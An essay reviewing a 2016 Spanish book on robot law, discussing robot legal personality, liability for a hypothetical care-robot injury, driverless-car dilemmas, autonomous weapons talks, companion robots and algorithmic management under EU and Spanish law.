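# Alejandro Sánchez del Campo's "Reflexiones de un replicante legal" (2016)

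## The book, its chapters and its use of science fiction

*Reflexiones de un replicante legal* (in English, "Reflections of a Legal Replicant: The Legal Challenges of Robotics and Disruptive Technologies") is a 153-page book by the Spanish lawyer Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet. Thomson Reuters Aranzadi, a law publisher in Navarre, released it in 2016. It surveys the legal questions that robots, artificial intelligence and several related technologies raise, and in places it uses science-fiction films to approach them. López Jiménez (2019) reviewed the book chapter by chapter in *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal*, published in the Mexican journal *Paakat*, and most of the description below draws on that review.

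Sánchez del Campo writes mainly for lawyers, but in language a general reader can follow. In a passage that López Jiménez quotes, he tells lawyers and "other economic and social agents" that they cannot, and must not, stand apart from what is happening. Nieto Mengotti makes the same point in the prologue, writing that where there is disruption, there is law. The line echoes the Latin maxim *ubi societas, ibi ius* (where there is society, there is law), and López Jiménez explains it by saying that jurists work with conflict.

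The prologue is in slight tension with the premise of chapter eleven, that technology is always ahead of the law. Both can be true if the prologue is about courts and the chapter is about parliaments. A legislature may take years to write a rule for driverless cars, but a judge hearing an injured pedestrian's claim has to decide it under existing rules. Article 1 of the Spanish Civil Code expressly requires judges to do this.

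### Robots, autonomy and disruption

The word "robot" comes from the Czech playwright Karel Čapek's *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1921), where it refers to artificial forced labourers who eventually rebel against humanity, as Lambea Rueda notes in *Robótica, cine y Derecho* (2019). In ordinary technical use, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts on it. Sánchez del Campo's subject is wider, since his chapters also cover programs with no body, such as an algorithm that picks workers for a task. Lambea Rueda also counts software robots alongside electromechanical and microscopic ones.

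A robot's autonomy is its capacity to make decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. Lambea Rueda adapts a scale of autonomy from the debate over autonomous weapons. At the bottom, a human completely controls the machine; in the middle, a human can at least stop it; at the top, the machine pursues its own objective and nobody can call it back. According to Santos González (2017), in *Regulación legal de la robótica y la inteligencia artificial*, the more artificial intelligence a robot has, the more autonomous it is and the less it depends on its manufacturer, owner and user. The definition matters to lawyers because those are the people an injured person would ordinarily sue. Autonomy does not imply consciousness, and in chapter ten, when Sánchez del Campo dismisses marriage between humans and robots, he lists robots' degree of autonomy and their lack of consciousness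 as separate considerations.

The book uses "disruptive technology" broadly, for any technology that upsets existing markets, habits and legal rules. The American business scholar Clayton Christensen popularized the phrase in the 1990s to describe something narrower, a cheap and initially inferior product that eventually displaces established firms. A driverless car easily fits Sánchez del Campo's definition because traffic law assumes a driver, though it might well not fit Christensen's.

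### The fifteen chapters

1. Machines that have beaten humans: IBM's Deep Blue at chess against Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
2. Legal personality for robots, rights for robots, and liability for the damage they do
3. Criminal law
4. Work, including hiring and dismissal by algorithm
5. Privacy, from drones and domestic robots to wearable devices and implanted chips
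6. Disruptive technologies: 3D and 4D printing, the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection), smart cities, driverless cars, and blockchain (a shared ledger that no central authority keeps)
7. Social robots, which converse with people and read their emotions
8. Lethal autonomous weapons
9. Transhumanism (the use of technology to exceed the limits of the human body), the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence outruns ours) and immortality
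10. Love and sex with robots
11. The regulation of new technologies
12. Recommendations for legislators, with an account of RoboLaw, a European Union research project on the law and ethics of robotics
13. The legal profession
14. Final reflections
15. Time travel

The chapters are uneven in scope. Chapter six covers half a dozen technologies, any of which could fill a book, while love and sex get a chapter to themselves. The level of detail probably varies too, but López Jiménez's examples show that Sánchez del Campo tends to take a striking case and use it to illustrate a legal difficulty.

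A good example in the criminal-law chapter is Sweetie, a computer-generated child that a charity put on internet forums to draw out sexual predators. About a thousand people of some seventy nationalities tried to make contact, and an Australian court convicted one man. Because the victim does not exist, a court has to decide whether the law punishes the attempt, and the answer depends on how each country words its offences.

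On privacy, the cases include Amal Graafstra and Kevin Warwick, who had chips implanted in their own bodies, in some cases connected to the nervous system. The chapter also covers who owns the data that connected devices collect. López Jiménez reports no conclusive answer, only the observation that raw data yield little without suitable software and hardware. That observation concerns economic value and does not settle ownership. Even if a firm has a claim to the software that makes the data useful, the person whose heartbeat the device recorded may still have a claim to the record.

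With 3D printing, anyone who has a printer and a design file can make a patented object at home, much as anyone with a computer could once copy a song. Sánchez del Campo discusses a proposal by Davis Doherty of Harvard Law School for a "Digital Millennium Patent Act", named after the American copyright statute of 1998, and a large public database of unpatentable 3D designs that anyone could use. Chapter nine turns to the length of human life. Every legal system rests on the assumption that people are born and die, and attaches consequences to both events, as in the rules on inheritance and life sentences. If people lived for several centuries, these rules would still apply as written, but their effects would be quite different from what lawmakers intended.

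### Replicants, Terminators and a patent from the future

The "replicant" of the title comes from Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982). Replicants are humanoid robots, more capable than the humans who made them, who rebel when they learn that their makers have given them short, fixed lifespans. Special policemen hunt them down. Martínez de Pisón, in *Yo, Robot* (2017), treats one scene as the heart of the film. The replicants' leader, Roy, uses his last moments to save the policeman who has been trying to kill him, and the viewer is left unsure which of the two is more human. The film was already a subject of Spanish legal writing, since Javier de Lucas had published a book on *Blade Runner* and the law in 2003.

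It is less clear why a lawyer would call himself a replicant, and López Jiménez does not explain it. The title may be a pun. In Spanish, *replicar* means to answer back and a *réplica* is a party's reply in court, so a "legal replicant" could be both an android and an advocate arguing in court. This is a guess, and Sánchez del Campo may have had something simpler in mind.

Chapter eight uses the Terminator, the killing machine of James Cameron's 1984 film, as shorthand for autonomous weapons, and moves quickly from the film to the United Nations. The book makes more use of *Back to the Future Part II* (1989), whose heroes travel from 1985 to October 2015, a date that had just passed when the book came out. The film's plot centers on a sports almanac that the villain takes back to 1955 and uses to win bets. In chapter fifteen, Sánchez del Campo considers what would happen to patents, intellectual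 property, image rights and industrial designs from the future if someone took them back in time.

López Jiménez does not report the book's answers, so this example is based on the patent rules instead. Suppose an engineer, Ana, invents a working hoverboard in 2045 and publishes the design. A time traveller copies it, returns to December 2026 and applies for a European patent the next morning.

The hoverboard is new. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, an invention is new if it does not form part of the state of the art, which is everything made available to the public, anywhere and by any means, before the filing date. Spain's Patent Act has the same test. In December 2026 nobody has seen a hoverboard of this kind, and Ana's publication doesn't count because it comes nineteen years later. But if the traveller rides the board down the street before he files, he will have made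 it public, and it will no longer be new. He must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled engineer of 2026 to build it, which he cannot do if it needs a material that nobody will know how to make until 2040.

Ana loses out. The patent office publishes the traveller's application after eighteen months, in 2028, so her own design is no longer new when she files in 2045.

The traveller is not the inventor, though, and Article 60 of the Convention gives the right to a patent to the inventor or to someone who takes over the inventor's right. The European Patent Office treats the applicant as entitled without investigating, and leaves any dispute to the national courts. Ana, who may be in primary school in 2026, would have to sue over an invention she has not yet made. The problem is worse if she gets the idea in 2045 from reading the traveller's published patent, because he copied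 it from her and so nobody invented it.

Time travel leaves the novelty rule largely intact, because that rule depends only on dates and public access, but the rule on entitlement breaks down because it makes sense only if a person made the invention before the filing. The need for a person as inventor also affects real applications. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on two European applications, and in December 2021 the European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal upheld their refusal because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity.

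### Fiction as a legal method

A film can raise a good question, but Spanish-language jurists disagree about whether it can also provide a legal rule. The disagreement matters in practice in Spain because, under the Civil Code, judges apply general principles of law when no statute or custom covers a case, so the people who supply those principles shape much of the law in a field with few statutes.

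Sánchez Morales (2021) argues in *Ciencia Ficción como Fuente de Principios Jurídicos para regular la Inteligencia Artificial* that science fiction should be the main inspiration for legal principles to govern AI. Engineers have long taken ideas from science fiction, and the public gets its picture of intelligent machines from it, so it is part of how people experience the technology. Sánchez Morales adopts a philosophy in which law grows out of such experience.

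Sánchez Morales tests this on autonomous weapons with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story: a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. A weapon that kills on command breaks the first law, so he tries to rewrite that law. "A robot may harm a human being" makes anyone a target. "A robot may harm some human beings" leaves open who they are and whether the machine must attack. "A robot may not harm some human beings" protects one's own side and openly abandons everyone else. The remaining option keeps Asimov's wording but stops counting the enemy as human, which he thinks is perhaps the worst of all. He finds no version the law could accept and concludes that limiting these weapons is urgent.

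The exercise is clever, but its conclusions don't depend on Asimov's laws. Sánchez Morales rejects the rewritten versions because they violate legal certainty, equality and human dignity, which were legal principles long before anyone wrote about robots. The same objections to the weapons could be made without Asimov, whose laws alone would show only that the weapons break a rule in a short story.

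Barrio Andrés (2019), in *Derecho de los Robots*, takes the opposite view when discussing much the same rule. His first principle of robot law is that people must be protected from any harm a robot causes. He grants that Asimov had already formulated it, but argues that a legal principle cannot derive from a novel and that Asimov's laws are badly insufficient for designers, producers and users, the people a court can hold to account. He also rejects an ethical rule as insufficient because the only penalty for breaking one, he remarks, is sin and possibly eternal damnation. He derives the principle instead from human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable.

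Barrio Andrés seems right about authority, since a judge who orders a manufacturer to pay has to cite something that binds the manufacturer. Barrio Andrés's argument still leaves fiction a fair amount of room, because a principle can appear first in a story and gain a legal basis later, which is roughly what he describes. Asimov's stories are also better as test cases than as legislation. As Martínez de Pisón notes, Asimov kept varying the interpretation of the three laws until their protective value was in doubt, and eventually added another to rank above them, on harm to humanity as a whole. The three laws are defective as rules, but a lawyer can learn from the plots how a tidy rule goes wrong.

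Sánchez del Campo appears to be doing something close to this second kind of reading. Nothing in López Jiménez's account suggests that Sánchez del Campo offers a film as authority for a legal rule, so the objection in *Derecho de los Robots* mostly does not apply to him. He does not need Sánchez Morales's stronger claim either. His approach fits better with the position of Martínez de Pisón, who calls science fiction "prospective science", an imaginative projection from present research that raises questions for legal philosophy without answering them.

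The questions that science fiction raises can also mislead. Anguita Ríos, writing on robots and civil law, observes that our fear of robots comes largely from cinema, and Lambea Rueda thinks that androids' human shape has encouraged proposals to treat robots as persons. A lawyer who starts from replicants and Terminators will tend to ask whether the machine is a person and whether it will turn on us. Sánchez del Campo's chapter plan partly corrects for this, since much of it concerns undramatic subjects, such as an insurer's use of data from household sensors or a program that ranks candidates for the job of typing in a restaurant's opening hours.

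## Robots as persons, as holders of rights and as causes of damage

Chapter two of the book covers legal personality, rights and liability, which are separate questions. A company is a legal person, though nobody worries about cruelty to it. Criminal law protects dogs even though they are not legal persons, and a dog's keeper is liable for the damage if it bites a visitor.

### Personality

Legal personality is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Under the Spanish Civil Code, people acquire it at birth. Companies, associations and foundations get it from statute so that they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in their own name.

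Sánchez del Campo argues that it would be useful to recognise some rights and obligations in robots, according to Núñez Zorrilla's *Los nuevos retos de la Unión Europea en la regulación* (2018), which cites page 29 of his book. He describes legal rules as the "rules of the game" that a society sets for itself, and says they have to change with the times and the will of the majority. He finds support in Article 3 of the Civil Code, which requires courts to interpret rules in the light of the social reality of their time.

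It is unclear which rights or which robots he means. This matters because a robot could be protected from being smashed without being a person, but one that could hold a bank account and be sued would be a person in a fairly full sense. Article 3 also supports his argument less than he thinks. It governs how existing rules are interpreted. The Code ties personality to birth and lists the other kinds of legal person, so no interpretation of it will make a robot a person, and Parliament would have to create that status.

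The Spanish parliament could probably make robots legal persons, so the real disagreement is over whether it should. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia. In November 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the law, over five dissents, on the ground that the legislature may choose its own means of protecting the environment. This precedent makes it hard to argue that Spanish law cannot recognise a person that is neither human nor an association of humans. Pérez Escolar (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, deplores it because she thinks it devalues human beings.

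Núñez Zorrilla thinks robots should not be legal persons, for two main reasons besides the danger of giving rights to unpredictable machines. The first is that a robot's will is never free, because a robot always belongs to somebody who decides whether it keeps running. This seems circular, since a robot belongs to somebody only because the law already classes it as property, as Roman law classed slaves. Her second reason, which is better, is that a company can act in law only because free and conscious people act for it, and a robot has no such people within it. Pérez García (2026), in *Personalidad jurídica e inteligencia artificial*, similarly treats the natural person as the condition for any personality that statutes create.

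### Protection without personality

López Jiménez says that the chapter considers giving robots rights, as legislators have done for animals in laws against mistreatment. He does not say whether Sánchez del Campo would give robots rights.

The comparison with animals does show that legal protection does not depend on legal personality. When the book came out, the Civil Code still treated animals as property, yet the Criminal Code already punished people who abused them. Article 333 bis of the Civil Code now describes animals as sentient living beings, but they are still not persons. Such laws impose duties on people, and lawyers disagree about whether those duties give animals rights.

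Animal protection laws exist mainly because animals suffer, but Sánchez del Campo says in chapter ten that robots have no consciousness. If he is right, there is no robot suffering to prevent. Kant gave a different reason for kindness to animals, which is that cruelty to them hardens people towards each other. That reason could also apply to a robot that screams when someone kicks it, whether or not it feels anything. But a law based on it would exist for the sake of humans, and the case for it would depend on evidence that kicking robots makes people crueller.

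### Marrying a robot

Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, thinks the law should let people marry robots. As López Jiménez reports it, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A human being has the right to marry whomever he or she chooses.
2. Someone may choose a robot.
3. So the law should allow that marriage.

Sánchez del Campo replies that this takes things to extremes. He sees no sense in any marital or sexual rights (presumably for the robot), given robots' current autonomy and learning capacity and, above all, their lack of consciousness.

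As it stands, the reply does not answer Marchant's argument, because he claims no right for the robot. The right in his first premise belongs to the human, and people have many rights that concern unconscious things, such as their houses. The reply also needs the premises that marriage requires the consent of both parties and that only a conscious being can consent.

The first of these comes from Spanish law. Under Article 45 of the Civil Code, there is no marriage without matrimonial consent, and Article 73 makes a marriage without it void. Marchant's opening premise is therefore too broad even for humans, since nobody has a right to marry a person who refuses.

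The premise about consciousness is harder to establish, and a robot's words alone cannot settle it. Sophia, a talking android built by Hanson Robotics, has said in interviews that it would like a family and would name a daughter after itself. Méndez Serrano (2024), in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, answers that the wish belongs to the designer of the algorithm. That may overstate the designer's role, since a program can produce sentences that nobody planned. Still, a machine built to converse would talk like this whether or not it wanted anything, so its saying "I do" would be poor evidence that it consented to marriage.

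Marchant could answer that the consent rule exists to stop people from being married against their will, and that an unconscious robot has no will to override. That is a fair point about one purpose of the rule, but marriage also creates mutual duties. Article 68 obliges spouses to live together, be faithful and help each other, and a robot cannot owe those duties unless the law first makes it capable of having duties. On this ground, whether a robot can marry depends on whether it has legal personality, not on whether it is conscious.

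Sánchez del Campo's own argument about marriage appeals to what robots are like "at present", so his conclusion would lapse if a later robot turned out to be conscious. The conclusion would be more permanent if he had argued simply that marriage is for human beings.

### Who pays for a broken hip

López Jiménez says that the book analyses liability in detail, but he does not say who Sánchez del Campo thinks should pay for damage caused by robots. The only proposal López Jiménez reports is to create zones for testing robots, which would not compensate anyone.

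To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a care company buys a robot that helps people out of bed and lends it to Carmen, who is 84. Her nephew Luis switches it on each morning. The robot adapts to the person it lifts, and over four months it learns that Carmen steadies herself quickly, so it lets go of her a little earlier each week. One morning she is dizzy from a new medicine. The robot lets go at its usual moment, and she falls and breaks her hip.

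Carmen can sue the maker under Spain's 2007 consumer protection statute. She must prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. Núñez Zorrilla argues that this requirement reintroduces fault, because proving a defect generally means showing that someone got the design, manufacture or instructions wrong. Carmen's robot left the factory in good order. It learned the timing that hurt her over four months in her bedroom, rather than from an engineer's program. The statute also treats a product as defective if it is less safe than others of the same series, but the others have since learned different timings in other people's homes.

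Carmen's best argument is probably that the maker should have set a minimum below which the robot could not reduce its support. Pérez Escolar argues more generally that makers choose whether to give a system the capacity to learn, so its unpredictability is only relative. Carmen would need an expert and the robot's records to prove her argument in court, but the maker probably holds those records.

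Carmen can sue the care company, which owns the robot, for breach of contract if they have a contract, and otherwise under the general rules on fault. Article 1903 of the Civil Code makes employers liable for harm their employees cause at work, and Núñez Zorrilla would extend this to robots. As the Code stands, a robot is not an employee, and an employer can avoid liability by proving that it took all due care. The company therefore has a decent defence if it followed the manual and kept up the maintenance. Núñez Zorrilla would remove that defence, though the company could still defend itself by showing that the robot had behaved correctly.

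Luis operated the robot, and under the ordinary rule in Article 1902 he pays only if he was at fault, as he would be if he knew about the dizziness and ignored it. Núñez Zorrilla would partly borrow a stricter rule from Article 1905, which makes whoever keeps or uses an animal pay for the harm it does, even if it has escaped. She would also make the owner pay when the user cannot. The Article 1905 rule fits this case awkwardly because it is meant to make the person who benefits from the animal pay, and the person who benefits from this robot is arguably Carmen.

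Article 1905 is nonetheless a good precedent. Animals act on their own impulses, sometimes in ways their keepers don't expect, and the law holds the keepers liable for the damage without having to make the animals legal persons.

### The electronic person

The European Parliament took up the idea soon after the book appeared. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission to consider, among other solutions, a specific legal status for robots in the long run. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might then be "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

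Pérez Escolar shows that the electronic person was only one hypothesis in the European resolution, in a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Under the resolution, responsibility must lie with a human, at least for now. Its final recommendations include the insurance and the fund but not the electronic person. Commentators have nonetheless often described it as a proposal to make robots persons.

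The idea also has a practical problem. Núñez Zorrilla points out that robots own nothing, so a court cannot order them to pay compensation. Someone would have to give the robot assets or insure it, and an insurance policy works just as well in the owner's name. Pérez Escolar discusses Guillermo Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla's suggestion that a "robotic foundation" could hold the assets. She objects that the Spanish Constitution reserves foundations for purposes of general interest, whereas companies build AI for profit.

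If the robot's assets ran out and the law let nobody else be sued, the victim would bear the rest of the loss. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, opposed any legal status for robots for a related reason. In an opinion of 31 May 2017, it called the status an unacceptable moral hazard, meaning that makers who no longer pay for accidents have less reason to prevent them. This seems to be the strongest objection to using electronic personhood to compensate victims, and it doesn't depend on any view about machine minds.

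Núñez Zorrilla describes a turn in EU policy from treating robots as persons to treating them as things, and cites this opinion as the Parliament's, though it was the Committee's. The Parliament itself rejected legal personality in a resolution of 20 October 2020, reasoning that AI systems do not need it because the harm they cause can almost always be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with them. The EU did settle on treating robots as things, but it had never really adopted the view that they are persons.

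Her own scheme keeps part of the idea of the electronic person. She would let victims choose to have the robot itself repair the damage, and compares this to the educational measures that Spanish law applies to young offenders, since the robot would come to understand what it had done. The proposal is odd in an article that classes robots as things, because an order for the robot to nurse Carmen would really be an order to whoever controls it.

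### The law in December 2026

The Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, and only one became law, the revised Product Liability Directive of October 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Makers are not excused because a system kept learning after its sale, as long as the learning remains within their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

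This would help Carmen a good deal in her claim against the maker, but she could still lose. The maker can rebut the presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The old rules continue to apply to products that reached the market before then, including a robot already in use in someone's bedroom. If Spain misses the deadline, victims will not be able to rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer, but Spanish courts will have to interpret the 2007 statute in line with it as far as they can.

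The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a defendant's fault to the harm an AI system caused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Carmen's claims against the company and Luis therefore still depend on the ordinary Spanish rules.

Pérez Escolar concludes that legal personality for AI is unnecessary because a good liability regime is enough. She adds that Spanish companies can commit crimes and have a right to honour, so the same might become true of an AI with personality. This is less convincing, since Parliament could exclude those consequences when it created the status, and she accepts that statutes shape what each kind of legal person can do. Her claim that AI does not reason or create is hard to defend in 2026, but her argument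 about liability does not depend on it.

Ruiz Osuna (2025), in *La personalidad jurídica de los autómatas inteligentes*, disagrees and proposes a new legal category between thing and person. His planned civil law of intelligent automata covers more than compensation, with sections on peaceful existence, physical integrity, property and the family. But he defines an "intelligent bot" as software with strong AI, deep learning, autonomy and sensibility, and he grants that a program without a body could hardly feel anything today. Pérez Escolar writes about products that companies sell now, so the two could agree about Carmen's robot and still disagree about one that could feel pain.

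## Driverless cars, autonomous weapons, social robots and algorithmic managers

Carmen's robot hurt her by mistake when it failed to keep hold of her. Four other chapters of the book deal with machines that raise legal questions even when they work as intended: a car that chooses whom to hit, a weapon that picks its own targets, a companion robot that imitates affection and a program that dismisses workers. López Jiménez mostly reports Sánchez del Campo's questions on these subjects. When López Jiménez gives an answer, it is often unclear whether it is his own or comes from the book.

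### The car and the school bus

One dilemma in chapter six involves a driverless car with one person inside that is about to collide with a school bus full of children. Should the software sacrifice the occupant or the children? More generally, should it save as many lives as possible or consider who the people are? López Jiménez calls such dilemmas hard to resolve and reports no answer from the book.

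The physics makes this case easier than it looks. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a stationary 12-tonne bus at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the bus's speed changes by less than 6 km/h and the car's by about 44. The children are jolted, and the car's occupant suffers most of the harm. If the only alternative is a concrete wall, braking and hitting the bus might well satisfy both a rule that saves the most lives and a rule that protects the occupant.

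The two rules lead to different choices only if the children are in real danger. Suppose the bus, carrying 20 children, has stopped beside a ravine. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 10% chance of killing its occupant and a 5% chance of pushing the bus over the edge, which would kill all the children. If it swerves into a pillar, the occupant has a 50% chance of dying and nobody else is at risk.

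| | Expected deaths in the car | Expected deaths on the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Swerve into the pillar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A car designed to protect its occupant brakes, while one designed to minimise expected deaths swerves. But if the bus has only a 1% chance of going over, braking causes 0.3 expected deaths and both cars brake. The second car swerves only if that chance is above 2%, so its software would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk in a fraction of a second.

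Manufacturers have a commercial reason to design driverless cars that put their occupants' safety first. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that protected them. This is a decent argument for letting legislators decide whom the cars should protect.

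Germany's legislature made part of the choice in 2021, when its act on autonomous driving required an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not put its occupants' safety above that of other road users. So the software may not spare the children because of their age, or put the occupant's safety above theirs. It is less clear whether the software may spare the children because there are 20 of them. The law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

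In 2017, the German government's ethics commission disagreed internally about whether driverless cars should count lives when a crash is unavoidable. The best case for counting is that nobody knows in advance whether they will be in the car or on the bus, so a rule that reduces total deaths lowers everyone's risk. That doesn't quite hold for people who always travel alone by car, because they would be sacrificed more often.

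International regulators have concentrated on how safely the cars drive overall. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and it must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also monitor its performance on the road and fit equipment that records safety data.

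Comparing the car with a competent human driver does not decide between the two rules, since competent drivers facing the bus might do either. But the comparison probably matters more for the number of deaths than the choice of rule does, because a car that brakes early gets into fewer dilemmas. Passengers in the United States already take more than half a million paid robotaxi rides a week, and Zagreb has become the first European city with its own service, according to *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* (2026), a report by the Swedish think tank Timbro.

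### Weapons that choose their targets

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. López Jiménez, describing chapter eight, writes that because these weapons already exist, the central issue is how to regulate them rather than whether to prohibit or permit them.

That reasoning is weak, because states agreed to ban chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines when both existed in enormous numbers. A weapon's existence makes a ban harder to enforce and gives the weapon's owners a reason to resist, but it does not make a ban pointless.

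The choice between banning and regulating is also less stark than the review implies, because one treaty could do both. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, with limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate. One example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit the weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and the same treaty could regulate the ship's gun.

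The case for such a prohibition is partly moral, since a machine would decide when and against whom to use force. Human Rights Watch also fears an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war. Insurance can compensate a victim, as with Carmen's robot, but punishing anyone for the harm is legally difficult. War crimes generally require intent, and a commander who launches a weapon in good faith does not intend the massacre it causes.

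Requiring human control has its own problems. Barrio Andrés (2024), in *Cuestiones actuales del derecho de los robots*, suggests that the law should require a "human in the loop" when a robot can do significant harm, but he warns that human and robot together may react too slowly. He also describes what the American researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a human is blamed for a system they had no real chance to control. An officer with two seconds to approve each of forty targets would be in that position. A ban on weapons without human control would achieve little if this kind of approval counted as control.

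Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The book takes up the 2015 meeting, which López Jiménez places in May, though UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) gives the dates as 13 to 17 April. Representatives of 88 countries attended, according to Morley's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015). Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban, Sweden proposed that states share information, and the head of the American delegation wanted to improve understanding before discussing outcomes. The delegates reached no consensus on how to control the weapons.

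On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to start developing rules. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban, and that the United States was among the opponents. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

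ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the experts have until 2028 and that any one of the 128 member countries can block the result. The Swiss foreign ministry describes their task as drafting an instrument to regulate the use of autonomous weapons, which is close to the position in López Jiménez's review. This similarity is weak evidence that the position is right, because under a consensus rule the countries can agree only to what the most reluctant government will accept.

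The claim that the weapons "already exist" also needs some qualification. In 2016 it was true of missile defences, but much less so of anything resembling the Terminator. Activists told ABC News that armed drones capable of striking independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites growing reports of such deployments.

### Robots that seem to care

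Chapter seven's main example is Pepper, a humanoid robot that the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank put in its shops. Pepper reads people's emotions and is meant to be their emotional companion. SoftBank stopped making it in 2020, and most artificial companions people talk to today are chatbots. Amelia, another of the chapter's examples, was already a program and could converse in twenty languages.

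The Danish Council of Ethics, an advisory body, asked whether it is acceptable to design robots so that certain people believe the robots have feelings. López Jiménez reports the question without an answer. He also mentions a code of ethics by academics at the University of Notre Dame for designers of robots that interact with humans. It calls for predictable behaviour and respect for privacy. Predictability is hard to achieve in a robot that learns from its user, as Carmen found.

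López Jiménez suggests that the shortage of doctors might justify leaving children and old people in the care of such machines. But a shortage shows at most that a robot may be better than nobody. Families and councils might also use cheap robots to replace visits that people now make.

A trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) is also relevant to the Danish question. They gave some Australian care-home residents with dementia a robotic seal called Paro, gave others the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and left a third group with their usual care. The working seal improved mood more than usual care did, but it did better than the disabled seal only at keeping people engaged. This suggests that much of the comfort does not depend on a machine that simulates a response. It does not entirely remove the worry about deception, since a person with dementia may believe that a soft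 toy is alive.

The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Both findings could be true if chatbots help for an evening but displace friends over several months.

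Barrio Andrés worries more about the company behind the robot. If people grow fond of a robotic pet, its maker can exploit the bond by charging for upgrades. The company can also slip advertisements into ordinary conversation or have the robot ask questions that draw out personal information, which he finds especially worrying with children.

The law mostly tries to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a human. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A Californian law in force since January 2026 has a similar rule for companion chatbots. It also requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break.

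These rules do not resolve the Danish Council's concern, because someone can know that she is talking to a program and still believe that it is fond of her. Barrio Andrés cites research in which people treat machines socially even when they know they are dealing with machines. The AI Act comes closer to addressing the concern by prohibiting deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of age or disability, when they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A robot might well break that rule by telling a widower with dementia that it will be sad unless he keeps buying upgrades, but probably not by merely telling him that it is glad to see him.

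The Act restricts reading emotions more than imitating them, at least at work. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may still use Pepper to read its customers' moods, but not its employees' moods.

### The algorithm as employer

In chapter four, Sánchez del Campo uses the example of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small tasks such as typing in a restaurant's opening hours or checking photographs of clothes. López Jiménez writes that an algorithm ranks the most suitable candidates and adjusts the pay, but clients have usually set the price and workers have usually chosen their own tasks. Uber, which he also mentions, is a better example of a company whose software allocates work and sets pay. Sánchez del Campo asks whether a virtual boss may hire, assess and dismiss people. López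 Jiménez doesn't report an answer to this question, though he does report the view that automation is unstoppable.

When the book came out, European law already gave people partial protection against algorithmic managers. The 1995 Data Protection Directive gave them a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation replaced that provision in 2018. Employers can still make such decisions in some cases, for instance when a contract requires it, but must then let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

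An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a program that ranks job applicants for a manager who interviews only the top three.

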